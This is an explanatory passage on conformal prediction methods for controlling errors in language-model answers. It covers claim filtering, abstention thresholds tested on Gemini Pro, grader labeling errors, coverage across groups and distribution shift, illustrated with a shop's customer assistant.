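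A better score can let the filter keep more true claims, and a perfect one would remove only false claims. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès combined four existing scores and trained the combination to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a target of 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so the filter still removed most claims.

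Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary. Their second method predicts how low the target must be for an answer to keep at least 70% of its claims, and reports that target with the answer. In one example, a reply about the shingles vaccine lost almost all its claims at a target of 90% but kept nearly all of them at 63%. The reported probabilities lay between 50% and 85% and closely matched how often the answers contained no errors. An answer with such a probability attached is more informative than an empty one, but a patient may not know how to use medical advice that has a 37% chance of containing a mistake.

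### Declining to answer

The assistant could also decline difficult questions and pass them to a clerk. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once, then ten more times with random variation, and counted how many of the ten answers agreed with the first. It declined to answer if the count was below a threshold.

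On a calibration sample of n questions, the tester picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 questions and an α of 10%, the model may give at most nine wrong answers. The average error rate on new questions is then at most 10%.

This rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. If the model declines 80 of 100 questions and gets half of the other 20 wrong, its error rate is 10% and it meets the target, but an answer that a customer receives has only an even chance of being right. The table gives results for the largest calibration samples, with the last column calculated from the two before it. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and Temporal Sequences contains questions about when a person could have visited a place, given the rest of their day.

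| Questions and target | Confidence score | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected number of matches | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Counted matches | 100% | 0% | – |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Probability of the answer | 22% | 8.4% | 11% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected number of matches | 12% | 8.2% | 9% |
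| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected number of matches | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |

The expected number of matches uses the model's probabilities for each possible count, so it can fall between whole numbers. With plain counts, the model declined every TriviaQA question, apparently because it was wrong too often even when all ten extra answers agreed with the first. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes with complete confidence.

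The shop's managers would rather know the error rate among the replies that customers receive. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. Its method multiplies the scores for successive parts of an answer and accepts the answer only if the product is at least 1 − α. Accepted answers are then correct with probability at least 1 − α, but the proof assumes that the scores are the true probabilities of being correct. If an answer has ten parts and the model gives each a 99% chance, the product is about 90%. If the real chance is 95% for each part, given that the earlier ones are right, the whole answer is correct only about 60% of the time.

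A fresh random sample avoids this assumption. The shop can fix the threshold, let the assistant decline messages accordingly, and have the clerks check a random 500 of the replies it gives. If 20 are wrong, the exact lower bound on accuracy is about 94% for answered messages from the same traffic. This is the ordinary guarantee applied to the assistant and its threshold together.

Dobriban describes using the same theorem without requiring the clerks to grade anything, by setting the threshold so that the system declines at most, say, 10% of prompts. This would help the shop plan how many clerks it needs, but it gives no information about errors. He wrote in 2025 that the statistical methods in his review, including these, were still mainly in research and that mainstream products usually did not use them.

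Methods that limit errors need calibration answers labeled right or wrong, and labeling mistakes carry over into the guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested three automatic graders against hand checks of 100 Temporal Sequences answers. Two measures of word overlap made 45 and 13 mistakes, and a language model made 4. They used the language model and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate, so a target of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare the medical claims with reference answers, some of which another language model had written, so their probabilities describe agreement with those references, not with a doctor's judgment.

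### When coverage differs between groups

Coverage is an average over all prompts, so it can be much lower for some kinds of prompt than for others. Suppose the shop uses a filter with a target of 90%, and 95% of its messages are routine requests while 5% are unusual ones. If 92% of the filtered replies to routine requests contain no errors, the average is still 90% when only 52% of the filtered replies to unusual requests are error-free.

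Cherian and colleagues studied biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and grouped them by how many people had viewed each page in January 2023. With a single threshold for everyone, errors were more common in biographies of less well-known people, about whom the model had probably seen less text in training.

If the groups don't overlap, the simplest remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each. Every group then needs its own calibration sample, with at least 9 items for a target of 90% and 99 for 99%, and many more for a stable result. When groups overlap, as when a message is both about a refund and in Polish, Cherian and colleagues use quantile regression, which fits the threshold as a function of the prompt's features. With a target of 90%, a threshold that is too low counts nine times as much in the fit as one that is too high by the same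 amount. The guarantee then holds in every group on the list.

With this method, the error rate for biographies was close to the target regardless of the person's popularity. The filter kept more claims about famous people than about obscure ones. But the scores predicted errors so poorly on this task that, to avoid removing too much text, the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography in their main results. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the prompt's features. It reports better reliability in subgroups, often with a better balance between coverage and set size.

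Neither method guarantees coverage for each individual prompt. Cherian and colleagues cite proofs that such a guarantee is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, unless the sets are too large to be useful. The tester has to name the groups in advance, and the guarantee still holds only on average within each group.

### When new prompts differ from the calibration sample

A guarantee for every group also holds when the groups become more or less common, as long as the requests within each group stay the same. If the shop's filter reaches 90% for both routine and unusual requests, it stays at 90% even if unusual requests rise to 40% of messages, as they did after the shop added its parcel page. Cherian and colleagues can extend their guarantee to other changes in the mix of prompts if the tester specifies the possible changes beforehand. They say other kinds of distribution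 shift need further research.

Chen and colleagues found that the filter's guarantee failed in practice when the calibration data differed from the data in use, or when they added distractors. They conclude that the calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. The shop again faces the problem of the missing sampling frame.

A broader objection to most estimates of a language model's uncertainty is that they are reliable only on average over a large collection of answers, while a customer wants to know whether one particular answer is right. A language model's inputs and outputs vary so much that this average can combine cases well represented in its training data with cases unlike anything in it. An estimator that doesn't separate the two can assign high confidence to both, and it may fail as soon as the second kind becomes more common. On this view, a statistical guarantee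 about the average is of little use, because shifts in the data are normal for language models.

A proposed remedy is to measure two things besides the model's usual confidence: how closely a new case resembles training examples the model got right, and how far it lies from the training data as a whole. The system would accept an answer only when all three are favorable. Otherwise, it could look for more information or pass the question to a person.

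The objection that average coverage doesn't tell a customer how far to trust one reply is correct, and the results for obscure biographies support it. The conformal theorem still holds for any score, as long as the data are exchangeable. A score that identified unfamiliar cases would let the filter keep more true claims and would probably make coverage more even. It could also be used to warn the shop about messages unlike those in its calibration sample. It would not detect a change that leaves the messages looking the same, such as a new returns policy that makes last month's correct replies wrong.
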